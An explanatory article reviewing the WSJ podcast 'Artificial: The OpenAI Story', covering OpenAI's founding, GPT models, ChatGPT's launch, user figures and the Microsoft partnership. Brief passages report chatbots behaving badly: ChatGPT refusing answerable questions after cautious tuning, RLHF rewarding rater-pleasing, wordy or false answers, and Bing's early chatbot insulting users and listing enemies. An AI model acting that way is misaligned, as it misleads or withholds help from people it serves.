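# "Artificial: The OpenAI Story" on ChatGPT's launch and the commercial race

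## The podcast series and its account of OpenAI before ChatGPT

*Artificial: The OpenAI Story* is a four-part podcast series about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Kate Linebaugh hosted the series, which ran from December 2023 to January 2024 in the feed of The Journal, the daily podcast from The Wall Street Journal and Spotify. It follows OpenAI from its founding in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, through ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

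OpenAI's goal throughout was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Linebaugh describes as a machine at least as smart as a human. Before the first episode came out, The Wall Street Journal wrote in its trailer notes, *Introducing* (2023), that OpenAI's leaders "would compromise nearly every one of their founding ideals" on the way to building one of the world's top AI labs.

The first episode, *The Dream*, appeared on December 3, 2023. According to its show notes (The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial*, 2023), it covers a 2015 dinner of Silicon Valley figures, the nonprofit lab they founded, and early employees' memories of trying to make it work. The second episode, released later that month, covers the language models that led to ChatGPT and the search for money to build them. The third, released in January 2024, covers ChatGPT, and the fourth, *Behind Sam Altman's Firing*, ended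 the series that month. Quotations from Episode 2 come from a machine-made transcript on the podcast directory Podchaser, and those from Episode 4 come from a similar transcript (The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial*). The main source for Episodes 1 and 3 is the show notes.

Linebaugh builds the episodes largely from interviews with people who were there. Much of Episode 2 comes from Melanie Subbiah and Ben Mann, who both worked on the model GPT-3, and Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and early OpenAI donor. Helen Toner, one of the board members who fired Altman, speaks in Episode 4 but declines to answer many of the questions. For people she did not interview, Linebaugh plays archive clips, such as a TED talk by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and a 2018 podcast in which Altman defends cargo shorts. Deepa Seetharaman, who covers OpenAI for the Journal, appears in both episodes, and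 her fellow reporters Keach Hagey and Berber Jin join her in the fourth. The three spoke to dozens of people for that episode, most of whom are not named. Altman declined to comment for Episode 2, and OpenAI declined to make him available for Episode 4, so listeners hear him only in recordings made for others.

### From Amazon reviews to GPT-3

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Such a model writes everything this way, from poems to computer code.

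In 2016, Subbiah trained a model on about 100,000 five-sentence stories for her senior thesis in college. She gave it first lines to continue, but the results were poor, and the characters often became nervous and went to buy a car. She reads a few of the stories aloud to Linebaugh and confirms that they were among the better ones.

The turning point came the next year, when Alec Radford, an early OpenAI researcher, trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Linebaugh says it wrote its own reviews by guessing the next word. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) instead describes a model that predicted the next byte, roughly one character, so it had to learn spelling before anything else. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

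The model kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, and the researchers were surprised to find that one of these numbers tracked whether a review was favourable. They had not given the model labels showing which of its training reviews were positive. When Radford and colleagues used that single number to sort film reviews into good and bad, they got 92.3% right; using all 4,096 numbers raised the score only to about 92.9%. The model had apparently learned the distinction because whether a customer is pleased helps predict the customer's next words.

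The researchers held the sentiment number at a positive or a negative value while the model generated text, and the reviews usually matched. One sample that Linebaugh plays, about an item that is hard to fit on a crib, belongs to the negative batch even though it opens with "Great little item." Linebaugh says that Radford asked for a positive review and the model wrote one, but the model could not take requests in that sense. The difference matters a little for the story because models that follow instructions typed in plain English came later, and that ability was a large part of what made ChatGPT usable.

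OpenAI took the result as a reason to build bigger models. "You've got to scale this thing," Brockman says in the TED clip. The paper's support for this was more mixed. On a large set of Yelp reviews, Radford and colleagues hit what they called a capacity ceiling, with accuracy rising by little more than 1% while the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. They attributed this partly to training the model only on product reviews, which contain little about the hospitality and atmosphere that people discuss in restaurant reviews. This supported using more varied text as well as bigger models, and OpenAI pursued both.

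OpenAI's next model used the transformer, a design from Google researchers that let computers process and learn from text more effectively. OpenAI trained it on 7,000 self-published novels, many of them fantasy and romance, then tested it on choosing the right ending for a short story and on reading-comprehension questions for middle schoolers. It got some right. GPT-2 (short for "generative pre-trained transformer") followed in 2019, trained on text from 45 million websites, according to Linebaugh. It could keep up a style for a whole passage, and it wrote a plausible news article about North Korea when the team asked for one. Mann and Subbiah saw the published results while working elsewhere, and both later joined OpenAI.

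They worked there on GPT-3, whose training text included web pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts, a collection of online books and all of English Wikipedia. Training took months. The finished model answered trivia questions, wrote simple apps and poems, and gave a decent recipe for breakfast burritos. Subbiah, who had started with the car stories, says it exceeded her expectations.

The team could also see that GPT-3 had faults. It gave convincing answers that were wrong, because training rewards such a model for producing likely text, and a false statement can be likely text. People might also use it to produce disinformation. It was also biased. Subbiah and her colleagues checked which professions the model tied to "he" and which to "she," found that it favoured certain pairings, and reported the problem in their paper. An outside academic tried prompts about religion. When he began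 a story with two Muslims walking into a mosque, GPT-3 continued with a line about looking like a terrorist, but when he began with two Christians walking into a church, it wrote about an ordinary, happy Sunday. A single pair of completions cannot show how often this happened, and Linebaugh gives no rate. The pronoun tests are better evidence because the team looked for a pattern across many professions. Linebaugh attributes the bias to the training text, most of which came from the internet and carried human prejudices.

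### The founding commitments

By this point OpenAI needed far more money than its donors had given. The series' main criticism of OpenAI concerns how it sought that money, and rests on what the founders had promised. In Episode 2 Linebaugh lists three commitments from 2015: to share OpenAI's research, to build AGI that was *safe*, and to work for the good of the world rather than for shareholders.

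Documents from the time support her account, but they also show that the founders tied openness to safety from the first day. The launch statement, which Conn (2015) reproduces in *OpenAI Announced*, sets the goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." According to Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, the lab would make any advances publicly available. But the founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely," a phrase that MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted. OpenAI went further on an early version of its mission page, where it said it expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, but ruled out secrecy "for private benefit."

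So the first commitment was weaker than Linebaugh's summary suggests. OpenAI could keep its word while holding back a dangerous model, but not while holding one back to please an investor. The commitment about shareholders had no exception.

### Paying for the models

OpenAI's founders and backers, including Elon Musk, Altman and Hoffman, pledged $1 billion in 2015 and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. But the models grew, and Musk left in 2018 and, according to Linebaugh, stopped funding the company.

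Altman turned to old friends for money. Hoffman, who had first pledged $10 million, recalls telling him that he was "more than happy" to put in about $50 million. Hoffman also joined the board, whose job was to hold the company's leaders to their mission. At a staff meeting, Altman asked him what he would do if Altman failed to take AI safety seriously and would not improve. Hoffman said he would fire him, and Altman told the staff that this was exactly what he wanted them to hear. Hoffman told the story to the Journal in September 2023, two months before the board fired Altman.

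Fifty million dollars was not enough for OpenAI, which said it needed billions, mostly for computing power. Seetharaman says hardly any donor, or group of donors, gives away that much. Altman considered government funding and even a new cryptocurrency. He settled on a for-profit arm, which OpenAI created in 2019. It could take money from investors, while the nonprofit board continued to govern the whole organisation. In a clip, Altman says that OpenAI needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much."

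Linebaugh leaves out the profit cap, which was supposed to supply the "not too much." OpenAI announced the new arm as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit and anything above it would belong to the nonprofit. Omitting the cap makes OpenAI's break with its 2015 position look more complete than it was. But investors still had an interest in earning returns up to the cap, so the company was no longer free of the need to generate a return.

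Linebaugh reads out OpenAI's reply that its mission and guiding principles have not changed. This is defensible for the mission, because the goal was still AGI for the benefit of humanity and the board still had the formal power to enforce it. The claim is much harder to defend for the principles, given how OpenAI worded them in 2015.

Altman found an investor in Microsoft. He ran into its chief executive, Satya Nadella, in a stairwell at the Allen & Co. conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, in the summer of 2018, and pitched him on the spot. The for-profit arm did not yet exist, although Linebaugh presents the meeting as something the new structure made possible. Talks picked up that winter. Mann helped prepare demonstrations to convince Microsoft's executives, he says, "that we were worth a billion dollars." The team showed the model writing code and fiction, translating, and doing mathematics,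 which did not yet work very well.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in the summer of 2019. Microsoft would invest $1 billion, the first of several investments, and OpenAI would get the computing power it needed. In return, Microsoft received the sole right to license OpenAI's technology for future products. That right is harder to reconcile with the promise of openness than any decision to delay a risky model, because it favoured an investor. OpenAI kept publishing research, including the GPT-3 paper, which described the model's biases, but reading about a model offers much less than being able to build on it.

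### The staff who left

Seetharaman reports that while the deal was still being negotiated, some OpenAI executives, engineers and researchers feared Microsoft would sell products based on OpenAI's technology before anyone had done enough safety testing. Mann, who had helped to make the sale, shared this fear. "To me, it felt kind of scary," he says. He thought a large company had different incentives from a small one and was hard to redirect, so he and others tried throughout the talks to make sure Microsoft understood how difficult it was to deploy such models. Microsoft declined to comment.

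Around the end of 2020, 11 employees left OpenAI, including several senior researchers. Seetharaman calls their departure a "great schism" and says the group included many of the architects of OpenAI's technology. Some of them, including Mann, started a rival company, Anthropic. According to Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff.

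Linebaugh's explanation is that the changes at OpenAI, with Microsoft's money at the centre, were "all too much" for employees who had worried about the deal. Dario Amodei rejected a similar explanation in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, answering "False" to the idea that the group left because of the Microsoft deal. He also denied that commercialisation drove them out; he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He acknowledged that there was much discussion of exactly how to do the deal. He said he disagreed over how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly, and over whether safety was more than something a company says because it helps with recruiting.

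He was blunter in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. He told her it was hard to stay because he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, who he felt were not honest and did not hold the values they professed. Disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave, he said, since people at Anthropic have those too. Mann says in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025) that the founders felt "safety wasn't the top priority there."

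The Journal's version has some support outside the podcast. In *Anthropic AI*, a page of working notes, Matuschak quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over the group's direction after Microsoft invested. That is also consistent with Amodei's account, because the deal could have set off arguments about other things. Nearly a year and a half passed between the deal and the departures, and in Episode 2 Mann describes his unease during the negotiations but never says he quit because of the deal. According to Fortune, Anthropic had itself raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon by September 2023, which counts against the idea that the people who left simply objected to corporate money.

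None of these witnesses is neutral. Amodei and Mann run a competitor that tells customers and recruits it is more careful than OpenAI, and a founding story about principle supports that claim better than one about a contract. But they agree with the Journal's reporters that a group of people close to the technology lost confidence in how OpenAI would handle it and left before the company had a mass-market product. Those who stayed had Microsoft's money and a language model that kept improving.

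## The launch of ChatGPT and how fast it spread

Episode 3 opens with Eric Davis, whose mother had died. He decides to use ChatGPT to say goodbye to her.

The second episode dealt mostly with people who built language models or paid for them. Linebaugh opens the third with a user's private experience, which shows how far the technology had moved beyond the lab. GPT-3 had reached the public mainly through software developers. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said copywriting was the one field where people managed to build a real business on it. ChatGPT needed no developer in between, so Davis could decide for himself how to use it. His story isn't evidence of how common such uses were, but by early 2023 other people were also using ChatGPT for makeshift therapy sessions.

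According to The Wall Street Journal's notes for the episode, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with "low expectations and little fanfare," and its surprise success gave the company its first chance to make a lot of money. The lack of fanfare is easy to confirm, but the claim about low expectations needs qualifying because people inside OpenAI expected different things.

### What OpenAI released

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could sign up to use online. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called this a "research preview," meaning an early release to gather feedback, and made it free during the preview. In a short Twitter thread quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Altman described it as "an early demo" that still had many limitations.

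ChatGPT ran on a model that was old by OpenAI's standards, a version of GPT-3.5 that had finished training in early 2022. Developers had been using the same basic models in their own software for almost a year. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT. One of them, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, said that it scored about the same as its predecessors on standard tests but was easier to use. Fortune compared ChatGPT to the iPod, which came out after other MP3 players.

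The new part was the conversation. People could type a question in plain English, complain about the answer, and try again. To make this work, OpenAI tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method it had already used on an earlier model, InstructGPT:

1. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with its InstructGPT examples and trained the model to imitate them.
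2. The trainers then chatted with the bot. OpenAI picked out some of its messages at random, had the model write several alternatives to each, and asked the trainers to rank them. A second model, called a reward model, learned from these rankings to score replies.
3. OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that scored higher, and went through the process several times.

The announcement gives an example of the difference this made. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

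But RLHF teaches a model to produce what raters like, which isn't always what is true or useful. The trainers preferred longer answers that looked thorough, so ChatGPT was wordy. It also kept reminding people that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that nobody had written that line in; the raters had ranked it highly. More seriously, the training had no source of truth to check answers against, so ChatGPT still wrote convincing falsehoods. When OpenAI trained it to be more cautious, it declined questions it could have answered correctly. OpenAI disclosed most of this on launch day. Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, later said that it "couldn't even do arithmetic" in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024).

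### The decision to release it

Altman recalls that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022. The company planned to launch a chatbot with that model early the next year. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release one built on an older model within two weeks, and they did so in 13 days. This account comes from a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*

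Roose's unnamed sources said the plan changed because some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first and thought feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one. The Atlantic similarly reported in a 2025 article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, that Altman hoped the release would beat a competitor and show how ordinary people might use the technology.

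Altman gave Stratechery a different explanation. He thought that if OpenAI released GPT-4 and the chat window together, people who had seen neither would feel as though a machine had passed the Turing test, the classic test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. So he wanted to release the chat window first, with the weaker model. Both motives could have played a part, and the tight deadline doesn't show which mattered most, because Altman also wanted to release the chatbot before the holidays. But Altman gave his account more than two years after the launch and had reason to prefer the version about preparing the public, while Roose published his a little over two months after the launch.

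Two weeks was enough because the chatbot already existed. Schulman said that people outside the company had been testing earlier versions for a few months. Forbes, as quoted by Willison, reported that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn, and The Verge describes a debate over making a narrower tool. But Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says in a podcast episode from OpenAI (2025) that weeks before the launch "we hadn't started on the project." He presumably means the public product, since the testing had begun by then.

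Altman says most people at the company didn't want to release ChatGPT because they didn't think it would be very good. They had spent months with GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 now seemed dull to them. Meta's BlenderBot chatbot had also flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. The night before the launch, according to the OpenAI podcast, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever asked ChatGPT ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. There was also the question of whether two more weeks of training would give a better model. Turley is glad they didn't wait, because they learned so much from users. For example, the team had left out chat history, which was the first thing people asked for.

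Some employees instead worried that OpenAI was rushing out something unfinished. The team applied the same safety standard as for earlier models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team didn't see ChatGPT as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use. Schulman said ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safer than other models in "limited evaluations". Leike said everybody at OpenAI tried to break it, as did outside groups.

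Leike's "everybody" is hard to reconcile with a 2023 Atlantic article, quoted in Willison (2023), which reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise ChatGPT had launched. These employees may have tested the model without knowing the launch date, but Leike was probably speaking loosely.

Comparing ChatGPT with older models was a reasonable way to check what it might write, but it did not reliably show what would happen once millions of people were using it. Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made problems the team already knew about "bubble up and become critical."

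### The "low-key research preview"

People at OpenAI often call the launch a "low-key research preview." The announcement used only "research preview," and Altman's thread used "research release." "Low-key" seems to have come from conversations inside the company. Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI and now hosts its podcast, remembers a meeting where people talked about the "low key research preview." Teo writes in *ChatGPT just turned one* that company leaders presented it this way while preparing the launch. None of these accounts names the person who first used the phrase.

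The phrase "low-key research preview" appears to have reached print in a 2023 Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, about a year after the launch. By then employees had put it on laptop stickers. Fedus used it in a post on ChatGPT's first anniversary, adding that outsiders probably thought the team was joking. In a May 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman promised "another low-key research preview," this time with a better name. ChatGPT had been called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until roughly the day before its launch.

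The Journal's notes for Episode 3 make the same point without using the phrase, which became a joke only because of what happened next. OpenAI was modest about the release at the time and had told staff not to frame it as a product launch.

### Counting the users

Before the launch, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Within five days, by OpenAI's own count, a million people had signed up. This is the most reliable of the early figures, although it measures sign-ups and doesn't show how many people came back.

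Days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted that ChatGPT had two million users. Roose reports that Altman thought it unwise to advertise such fast growth, so he asked Brockman to delete the tweet. With OpenAI saying less, outsiders' figures for the next few weeks varied widely. In early 2023, Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* put the total at "5 million-plus." Roose's sources told him in February that it was more than 30 million. Analysts at the investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January.

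The UBS figure, which became the famous one, rests on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates how many people visit websites. Similarweb doesn't have OpenAI's records. It works partly from browser extensions that report which sites their users visit, and estimates everyone else's behaviour from theirs. If those users are unusually keen on new technology, the estimate will be too high. Web traffic is also a weak guide to how many people use a chatbot. Someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted as two visitors, and someone who left because the servers were full may be counted the same as someone who chatted for an hour.

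Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers 30 million users a much more reliable figure than 100 million, and a rough calculation gives this some support. Roose's sources also said that ChatGPT was getting about five million visits a day, or 150 million a month. That is one and a half visits per person if there were 100 million users and five if there were 30 million. Five seems more plausible for a product people were so excited about. However, a Pew Research Center poll found that 14% of American adults, or around 36 million people, had tried ChatGPT by March 2023, so 100 million worldwide in January may have been too high but wasn't absurd.

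Whether ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier consumer app depends partly on which figure is used. UBS analysts wrote that they could not recall a faster rise. They estimated that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram about two and a half years. ChatGPT clearly grew faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million.

The comparison with TikTok is less certain. Altman announced that ChatGPT had 100 million *weekly* users on November 6, 2023, more than 11 months after the launch, according to Gergely's *Inside OpenAI*. ChatGPT must have passed 100 million monthly users before then, because a monthly count includes every weekly user, but only the Similarweb data puts this as early as January. The Journal's notes call ChatGPT "one of the fastest growing consumer apps in tech history," which is true on any of these figures except perhaps Forbes's.

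ChatGPT kept growing after that. By its third anniversary, in November 2025, it had hundreds of millions of weekly users, according to The Atlantic.

### How surprised OpenAI was

OpenAI's lack of preparation is the best evidence that it didn't expect ChatGPT to be a hit. Turley says the company ran out of graphics processors and database connections, and that "nothing was really set up to run a product." Over the winter break, visitors often found a page with a poem, written by a language model, telling them that ChatGPT was down. According to Forbes, OpenAI moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training and gave long-term work on its next models lower priority.

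Turley remembers that on day one he wondered whether the dashboard was broken. On day two he thought ChatGPT might be a local craze in Japan, and on day three that it had gone viral but would fade. By day four he thought it would change the world. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, says he didn't expect anything like it either.

"None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes of ChatGPT in 2023. On the first anniversary of its launch, he wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. But his "none of us" is too sweeping, because Fedus said a private test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy ChatGPT, and Schulman had expected it to find a following, though not a mainstream one.

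Altman told Stratechery that the response was "a shock," but that he had expected ChatGPT to do well and had pushed for the release when most of his staff were against it. He said OpenAI had discussed building a chatbot even before it offered GPT-3 to developers, and had noticed developers chatting with its models on a page meant for testing them. His claim to have expected success could be hindsight, but his launch-day thread did predict that talking to computers in ordinary language would be "a big deal." He apparently didn't expect the interest to last, though. Mayne remembers him telling staff at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that it would die down.

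The surprise was mostly about how many people used ChatGPT. Altman now thinks it helped that OpenAI had launched with the weaker model, because GPT-4 would have drawn even more people when the company was already struggling to keep ChatGPT running.

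## GPT-4, Microsoft and the race among AI companies

OpenAI "moved quickly to cash in" on ChatGPT, according to the show notes for Episode 3, which also direct listeners to a Wall Street Journal report on the company's partnership with Microsoft. Episode 2 ends before ChatGPT's launch, according to Podchaser's transcript, and by Episode 4 Microsoft is already OpenAI's biggest investor. Linebaugh doesn't mention ChatGPT's paid version, Microsoft's new Bing search engine, GPT-4 or Google's response in either of those two episodes.

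OpenAI badly needed the money. According to documents reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), the company projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022. It expected to spend about $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other expenses. Kahn gives the projected net loss as $544.5 million, but that is the sum of the three costs. Subtracting the revenue gives a loss of about $515 million.

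ChatGPT added to OpenAI's costs. Altman told Elon Musk on Twitter that each chat cost "single-digit cents" in computing. Roose's sources reported five million visits a day, which would cost between $1.5 million and $13.5 million a month at one chat per visit. OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to bring in customers, and it forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024.

OpenAI introduced a paid version on February 1, 2023, nine weeks after ChatGPT's launch. *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) described it as a "pilot subscription plan" for $20 a month. Subscribers got faster answers, new features first and access at busy times. That access was much of the plan's value at first, because the free version was so often full. OpenAI kept the free version and said subscriptions would help pay for it. Based on the rough figures above, between 75,000 and 675,000 subscribers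 would have covered the computing bill, a small share of ChatGPT's tens of millions of users.

### What Microsoft paid for

On January 23, Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI, after earlier investments in 2019 and 2021. It didn't disclose the amount. Kahn reported that the new investment could reach $10 billion, which would bring Microsoft's total to $13 billion.

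Microsoft gave OpenAI cash and built supercomputers for it. In return, OpenAI had to run all its research and products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so some of the cash presumably came back to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft could also put OpenAI's models into its own software and sell access to them through Azure. A week earlier, it had given Azure customers broad access to OpenAI's technology, as Carpenter (2023) reported in *Microsoft leveraged its cloud business to access OpenAI's tech*. But the January agreement let each company sell the technology independently, so Microsoft was funding a competitor.

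Microsoft would also get most of the early profits. According to Kahn's documents, OpenAI's first investors would recover their capital, and then Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had earned back its $13 billion. After that, its share would fall to 49% until it had made $92 billion in profit. The other investors and the employees would also get 49%, until they had earned about $150 billion. After everyone reached these limits, their shares would go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

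Kahn summarized the arrangement as "OpenAI is lending the company to Microsoft." The loan looked likely to last a long time, because OpenAI was losing half a billion dollars a year and would need more than $17 billion in profits just to repay Microsoft's investment at the 75% rate. The limit on returns that OpenAI had introduced in 2019 still existed, but for Microsoft it was now about seven times its investment.

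Microsoft could wait, since $13 billion was about 15% of its pretax profits for the previous 12 months. It also had a nearer-term opportunity in search. Google had more than 90% of that market and Bing about 3%, and Google's search revenue for the first nine months of 2022 was $120 billion.

### The new Bing and GPT-4

Microsoft presented the new Bing on February 7, with a chatbot that could answer questions in sentences instead of returning a list of links. The chatbot was secretly running GPT-4, according to the notes for The Verge's podcast episode *GPT-4 is coming for your work tools* (March 2023). So some members of the public were using OpenAI's strongest model about five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

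At first, the chatbot gave wrong answers, insulted people, made a list of enemies and told one person it was in love with them, according to Windows Central's *Recapping Microsoft's layered relationship with OpenAI*. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of turns in a conversation.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. The model could process pictures as well as text, and it did much better on exams than its predecessor. In ChatGPT, only Plus subscribers could use it, which gave people a better reason to pay than shorter waits. That same week, Microsoft announced Business Chat, an assistant for work, and Google announced AI features for Gmail and Google Docs. Programmers had been using Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, since before ChatGPT came out. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained further on code.

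The phrase "cash in" fits some of these steps better than others. The subscription was a direct attempt to make money from ChatGPT's users. GPT-4 wasn't a response to ChatGPT's success, because OpenAI had trained it and planned its release before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft was testing its Bing chatbot before ChatGPT launched, according to the technology site The Decoder. Kahn notes that OpenAI was already raising money when it released ChatGPT, though the company called the timing coincidental. The chatbot's popularity didn't start the investment talks, but it must have helped in them.

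### Backer and competitor

The Episode 3 notes recommend the Journal's June 2023 report *The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom*, by Tom Dotan and Deepa Seetharaman, who also appears in the series. They called the partnership an "open relationship," a phrase Gizmodo quotes. The news site BlockTempo published a long retelling of the report in Chinese.

OpenAI and Microsoft were selling much the same thing. Some businesses were confused to hear a pitch from OpenAI's salespeople and later another from Microsoft's Azure team. Only months before, Brockman had told Kahn that the partnership spared OpenAI from "hiring thousands of salespeople," which he thought might change the company. OpenAI also supplied Microsoft's rivals. Salesforce used OpenAI's technology in Einstein GPT, which could write marketing emails and competed with features in Microsoft's software.

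Many smaller search engines rely on Bing's results, which gave Microsoft leverage when OpenAI talked to some of them about licensing its models. When Microsoft launched the new Bing, it changed its terms to charge much higher fees to search engines that added an AI chatbot. DuckDuckGo shut down DuckAssist, a feature built with OpenAI's technology, within weeks of announcing it. The Decoder attributes the shutdown to the fees. BlockTempo's fuller account reports both events without saying that one caused the other, so the link is plausible but less certain than The Decoder suggests.

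Releases also caused friction. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and some Microsoft employees worried that it would overshadow the new Bing. OpenAI's own staff had about two weeks to get ChatGPT out, which helps explain the short notice. Early in 2023, OpenAI warned Microsoft against rushing out a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, saying that reducing inaccurate and strange answers would take time. Microsoft went ahead, and Bing's early behaviour showed that the warning was justified.

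Some Microsoft researchers also complained that they couldn't see inside the models their company was paying for. A few teams had access to the code and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but most employees had to treat OpenAI like any other outside supplier.

Dotan and Seetharaman relied on unnamed people for much of this, and Microsoft disputed their account. In an interview for Seo (2023), *Microsoft defies media report of issues in tie with OpenAI*, Eric Boyd, who led Microsoft's AI platform team, denied that the partnership had problems. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had said in April that each company's growth helped the other. That can be true while they compete for the same customers, because Microsoft earned money from OpenAI's computing and had a claim on its profits. The evidence that they competed doesn't depend on anonymous sources, since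 both companies sold the models openly and the January announcement allowed for it.

The report also gives Microsoft a 49% stake. That figure matches the share of profits in Kahn's documents, but OpenAI later clarified that Microsoft held no equity. Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but could not direct it. In Episode 4 of The Wall Street Journal's series, Seetharaman says the board told Microsoft about Altman's firing only a couple of minutes before announcing it. Yet Microsoft could offer jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, which helped the staff force his return. Microsoft came out of the crisis with a non-voting board seat.

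Kahn reported a valuation of $29 billion for OpenAI in January 2023. The employee share sale that Altman's firing interrupted that November would have valued the company at almost $90 billion. Linebaugh uses that figure mainly to explain that staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. At the end of the episode, she calls OpenAI "the big tech of AI."

### How rivals responded

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best documented. Its executives declared a "code red," according to New York Times reporting that Kahn summarises. Chief executive Sundar Pichai held meetings to change the company's AI strategy, and Google planned to release 20 new AI products and demonstrate a chatbot for search within the year.

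Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had held it back for fear that misuse would damage its reputation. In an internal presentation, Google now said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take in light of ChatGPT. This is much stronger evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the order of events, because Google's own staff named it as the reason.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, the day before Microsoft's Bing event, and at first let only selected testers use it. The radio programme Science Friday discussed both announcements that week. Google's hurry showed in its promotional material, where Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google wanted a chatbot out soon because of ChatGPT. It probably chose that Monday because of Microsoft, though this is inferred from the dates.

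The case for a chain reaction is weaker with Meta and Anthropic. Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers in late February, but it had put out Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT, so it didn't need OpenAI's example to start releasing models. Anthropic opened its chatbot, Claude, to customers on March 14, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, so Claude can't have been a reply to that announcement. Anthropic had also built a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT had shown both companies how many people wanted such a product, which may well have affected their timing, though the dates alone can't establish that.

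OpenAI had been under similar pressure. A former employee told Kahn that the company had limited access to its image generator DALL-E 2 for fear of misuse, then quickly dropped the limits when Midjourney and Stability AI released competing products. OpenAI says it widened access only after careful testing made it confident in its safety systems. Some of Roose's sources said executives were also afraid of being second with ChatGPT. So the race was already under way in November 2022, and ChatGPT then showed that a chatbot could find a mass audience.

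### The race since the series

In December 2025, three years after Google's "code red," Altman sent a "code red" memo to all OpenAI employees because Google's Gemini was catching up with ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal covered the memo in *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Problem*, another episode of The Journal podcast. In the episode's notes, the Journal asks whether the company that started the AI race was at risk of falling behind.

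The partnership with Microsoft has loosened as well. In an annual report, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in AI and search, as GZERO Media's *Are Microsoft and OpenAI friends or foes?* noted. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI and Microsoft sign new $135 billion agreement to deepen AI partnership*. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products on any company's cloud and will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.

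Microsoft also earns a great deal from OpenAI as a customer. It booked $24.1 billion in revenue from their commercial arrangements in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In the next three months it took in another $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). These figures don't deduct what Microsoft spends on the data centres behind them. The $10 billion from that one quarter equals the most that Microsoft was reported to be investing in OpenAI in January 2023.

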